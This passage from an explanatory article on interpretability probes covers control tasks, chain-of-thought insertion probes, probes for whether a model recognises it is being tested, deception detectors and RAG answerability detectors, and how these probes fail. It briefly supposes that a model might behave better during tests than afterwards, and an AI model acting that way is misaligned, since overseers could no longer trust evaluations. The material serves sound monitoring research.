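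The most interesting case is "for", which accounts for 11 of the causality tokens but usually belongs to another category, so the probe needs context to label it correctly. But the test set contained only eight causality tokens, of which the probe found six, and Bei and colleagues are cautious about this category. They also note that their annotation guide ties narrative categories to word classes, and they propose a baseline using only parts of speech as future work.

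The same comparison has exposed a problem with how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, which are trained without labels. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Researchers often have a language model describe each feature, then score how well the description predicts which texts activate it. The 2025 paper *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* applied this procedure to networks with random weights and found that, in many settings, the scores were similar to those for trained networks. Random networks preserve word identity, and a feature that responds to one word is easy to describe. A high score therefore doesn't show that the network learned the features in training.

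### Building a control around the shortcut

Hewitt and Liang designed their control task to expose probes that memorise a label for each word, but the same approach can expose other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) adapts it to a property unrelated to word types.

They studied chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. They took the model's vector at each token of the reasoning and inserted it into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. A linear probe then had to predict from the vector alone whether the second run would give the correct answer. Most insertions fail, so they measured the probe's performance by AUROC, which doesn't reward always predicting failure. Over 25 reasoning tasks, the probe's AUROC averaged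 0.84 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

A probe could do better than chance by detecting only a vector's position in the reasoning, because early vectors produce the correct answer more often than later ones. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested for this shortcut with two controls. In one, they gave each position a single random label, which applied to every question. In the other, they kept the real labels but shuffled them among the vectors at the same position.

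| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Selectivity | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Real labels shuffled within positions | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity | 0.284 | 0.263 |

(Selectivity was calculated before rounding.)

The first control more closely matches Hewitt and Liang's. It measures how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels by position, while the second measures how much position helps with the real task. Suppose insertions succeed for 30% of questions at token 10 and for 10% at token 200. Shuffling the labels within each position keeps those rates but makes it random which questions succeed, so the probe can only learn that insertions succeed more often at token 10. On Llama, the real probe beat guessing by 0.34, and position accounted for only about 0.05 of that.

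The probe might also use other shortcuts, such as recognising easy questions, since some may be so easy that most insertions succeed. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested each probe on questions that were not in its training data, which stops it from memorising individual questions but not from recognising easy ones. Shuffling labels within positions mixes the labels of easy and hard questions, so any advantage from recognising easy questions counts towards selectivity. Shuffling the labels within each question instead could test for this.

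Probe accuracy may also depend on the word at each position. A probe trained on vectors from just before the model writes its final answer might succeed only because the model was about to produce that answer. A classifier given only the token and its neighbours would show how much of the score those words explain.

### Probes as detectors

A detector may use a shortcut if the shortcut still works where people deploy the detector. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied whether models distinguish tests from real use. This matters for safety because a model that recognises a test might behave better during it than afterwards, which is closely related to deception.

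The probe was built from 16 pairs of short prompts. In each pair, one prompt tells the model that it is talking to a real user, and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. The probe's direction is the average difference between the model's final vectors for the two kinds of prompt, and a new prompt's score is how far its vector lies along that direction. The probe was then tested on very different data, namely real conversations with chatbots and prompts from MASK, a benchmark that measures whether models are honest.

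The probe's AUROC was above 0.7 at the best layer in all six models, but it could still rank nearly a third of pairs in the wrong order. At several layers, especially in the Olmo models, AUROC fell below 0.5, so the probe's direction ranked more pairs wrongly than correctly on the new data. In the 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model, AUROC was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and then settled near 0.5.

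These scores have the same weakness as the contamination probe's when used as evidence that the models represent being tested. MASK prompts and chatbot conversations differ in topic and format as well as purpose. Heidari and colleagues compared their direction with a random probe, which rules out the possibility that any direction would separate the two sets. A text-only classifier would test whether the style of the prompts is enough to separate them. The early peak in Nemotron suggests that it might be, since the earliest layers are closest to the words.

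The best score across layers is an optimistic estimate of how the probe would perform as a detector. The best layer differs between models, and someone monitoring a model has to choose the layer and the direction of the score before seeing the results.

It is also hard to check such a detector against what a model says about itself. At least 93.9% of the models' responses to MASK prompts expressed no suspicion of a test, and the correlation between expressed suspicion and the probe's score never exceeded 0.19. The models may have recognised tests without mentioning it, or the probe may have been detecting something else. Detectors of deception have the same problem, because a false statement can be an honest mistake and the model's own account is not a reliable label.

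### Changed documents, changed models

Huq and colleagues designed their probe for practical use, to decide whether a RAG system should answer a question. Small changes to the instructions had little effect on the probe's accuracy, but putting the question before the documents lowered it more. They also trained probes with five documents per question and tested them with more.

| Test | Qwen3-4B (%) | Llama-3.2-3B (%) |
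|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on 5 documents | 85.8 | 83.8 |
| Trained on 5, tested on 20 | 80.8 | 67.5 |
| Trained and tested on 20 | 82.1 | 71.7 |

Most of the decline remained after the probe was retrained on 20-document inputs, so longer inputs made the property harder to decode in general. The rest, about 1 point for Qwen and 4 for Llama, came from using the original probe on longer inputs than it was trained on.

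They also applied the probes to RAGTruth, a collection of naturally occurring examples with no separate label for contradictions. Accuracy was 84% to 92%, but macro-F1, which counts both classes equally, was only 0.63 to 0.65. For two of the four models, accuracy was 91% and macro-F1 was 0.63, which implies an F1 of about 0.31 on the rarer class. These figures also imply that always choosing the more common class would have been right about 89% of the time or more. High accuracy here is therefore weak evidence that the detector catches the cases it is meant to find.

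Detectors of rare events always face this problem. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 answers are deceptive, and that a detector catches 95 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the honest answers. It then raises 999 false alarms, so fewer than one in eleven of its alarms is correct. Such a detector can still have an excellent AUROC, because AUROC averages over all possible thresholds. Someone deciding whether to use it needs the error rates at the threshold they would set.

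Huq and colleagues, for example, report that their probe labelled an unanswerable or contradictory example as answerable in 6% to 14% of cases, depending on the model. When they kept only the most confident half of its predictions, this rate fell to 1.3% on average, but this left the other half undecided.

A detector should also beat simpler alternatives. Huq and colleagues compared theirs with prompts that asked the model to report when the documents were insufficient or contradictory. On Qwen3-4B, the probe scored 89% and the best prompts 80%. On gpt-oss-20b, the best prompt matched the probe at 82%. For a deception detector, another natural alternative is a classifier that reads only the model's answer, since the probe is useful only if the vectors contain information that the answer doesn't. Braun avoids part of this problem by reading the vectors before the answer appears, because once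 the correct answer is in the text, a probe can pick up the probability the model assigns to it.

A detector can fail when the task changes. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained probes on one reasoning task and tested them on others. For each model, the probes did better than chance in 587 of 600 tests, but the average AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.66 on Llama and from 0.80 to 0.63 on Qwen. This transfer supports the claim that successful vectors have something in common across tasks, but it is too weak for a dependable detector.

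A probe can also fail when developers update the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that a probe trained at one stage of a model's training performs worse at another. Two studies suggest that the largest change occurs between the base model and its fine-tuned versions. Huq and colleagues found that probes transferred well between three versions of OLMo-2 with different amounts of fine-tuning, but not between those versions and the base model. Heidari and colleagues found nearly identical directions in the fine-tuned versions of Olmo 3, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998, compared with 0.72 to 0.83 between those versions and the base models. A developer who trains a detector on a base model should therefore expect to rebuild it after fine-tuning.

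### Which control does each claim need?

| Claim | Control or test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The vectors carry some information about the property | Shuffled labels, repeated many times | The real score falls within the range of the shuffled ones |
| The vectors make more of the property available than the text's surface does | The strongest text-only classifier, including comparisons between passages | The text-only classifier scores as well |
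| Training the network made the property easier to decode | An untrained network of the same design | The untrained network scores as well with the same number of labels |
| The probe did not rely on memorised labels | A control task with arbitrary labels fixed by word, position or another shortcut | The probe does nearly as well on the arbitrary labels |
| A known cue does not explain the score | Real labels shuffled among examples that share the cue | The score barely falls |
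| The probe responds to the property and not to something that usually accompanies it | New examples that separate the two, such as harmless duplicate documents | The probe follows the accompanying feature |
| The model uses the property | An intervention on the vectors, compared with equally large random changes | The model's output changes no more than under random changes |
| The probe works as a detector | New kinds of data, with the layer and threshold fixed in advance | Too many misses or false alarms, or no advantage over reading the text |
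| The detector will keep working after an update | A new test on the updated model | The error rates rise |
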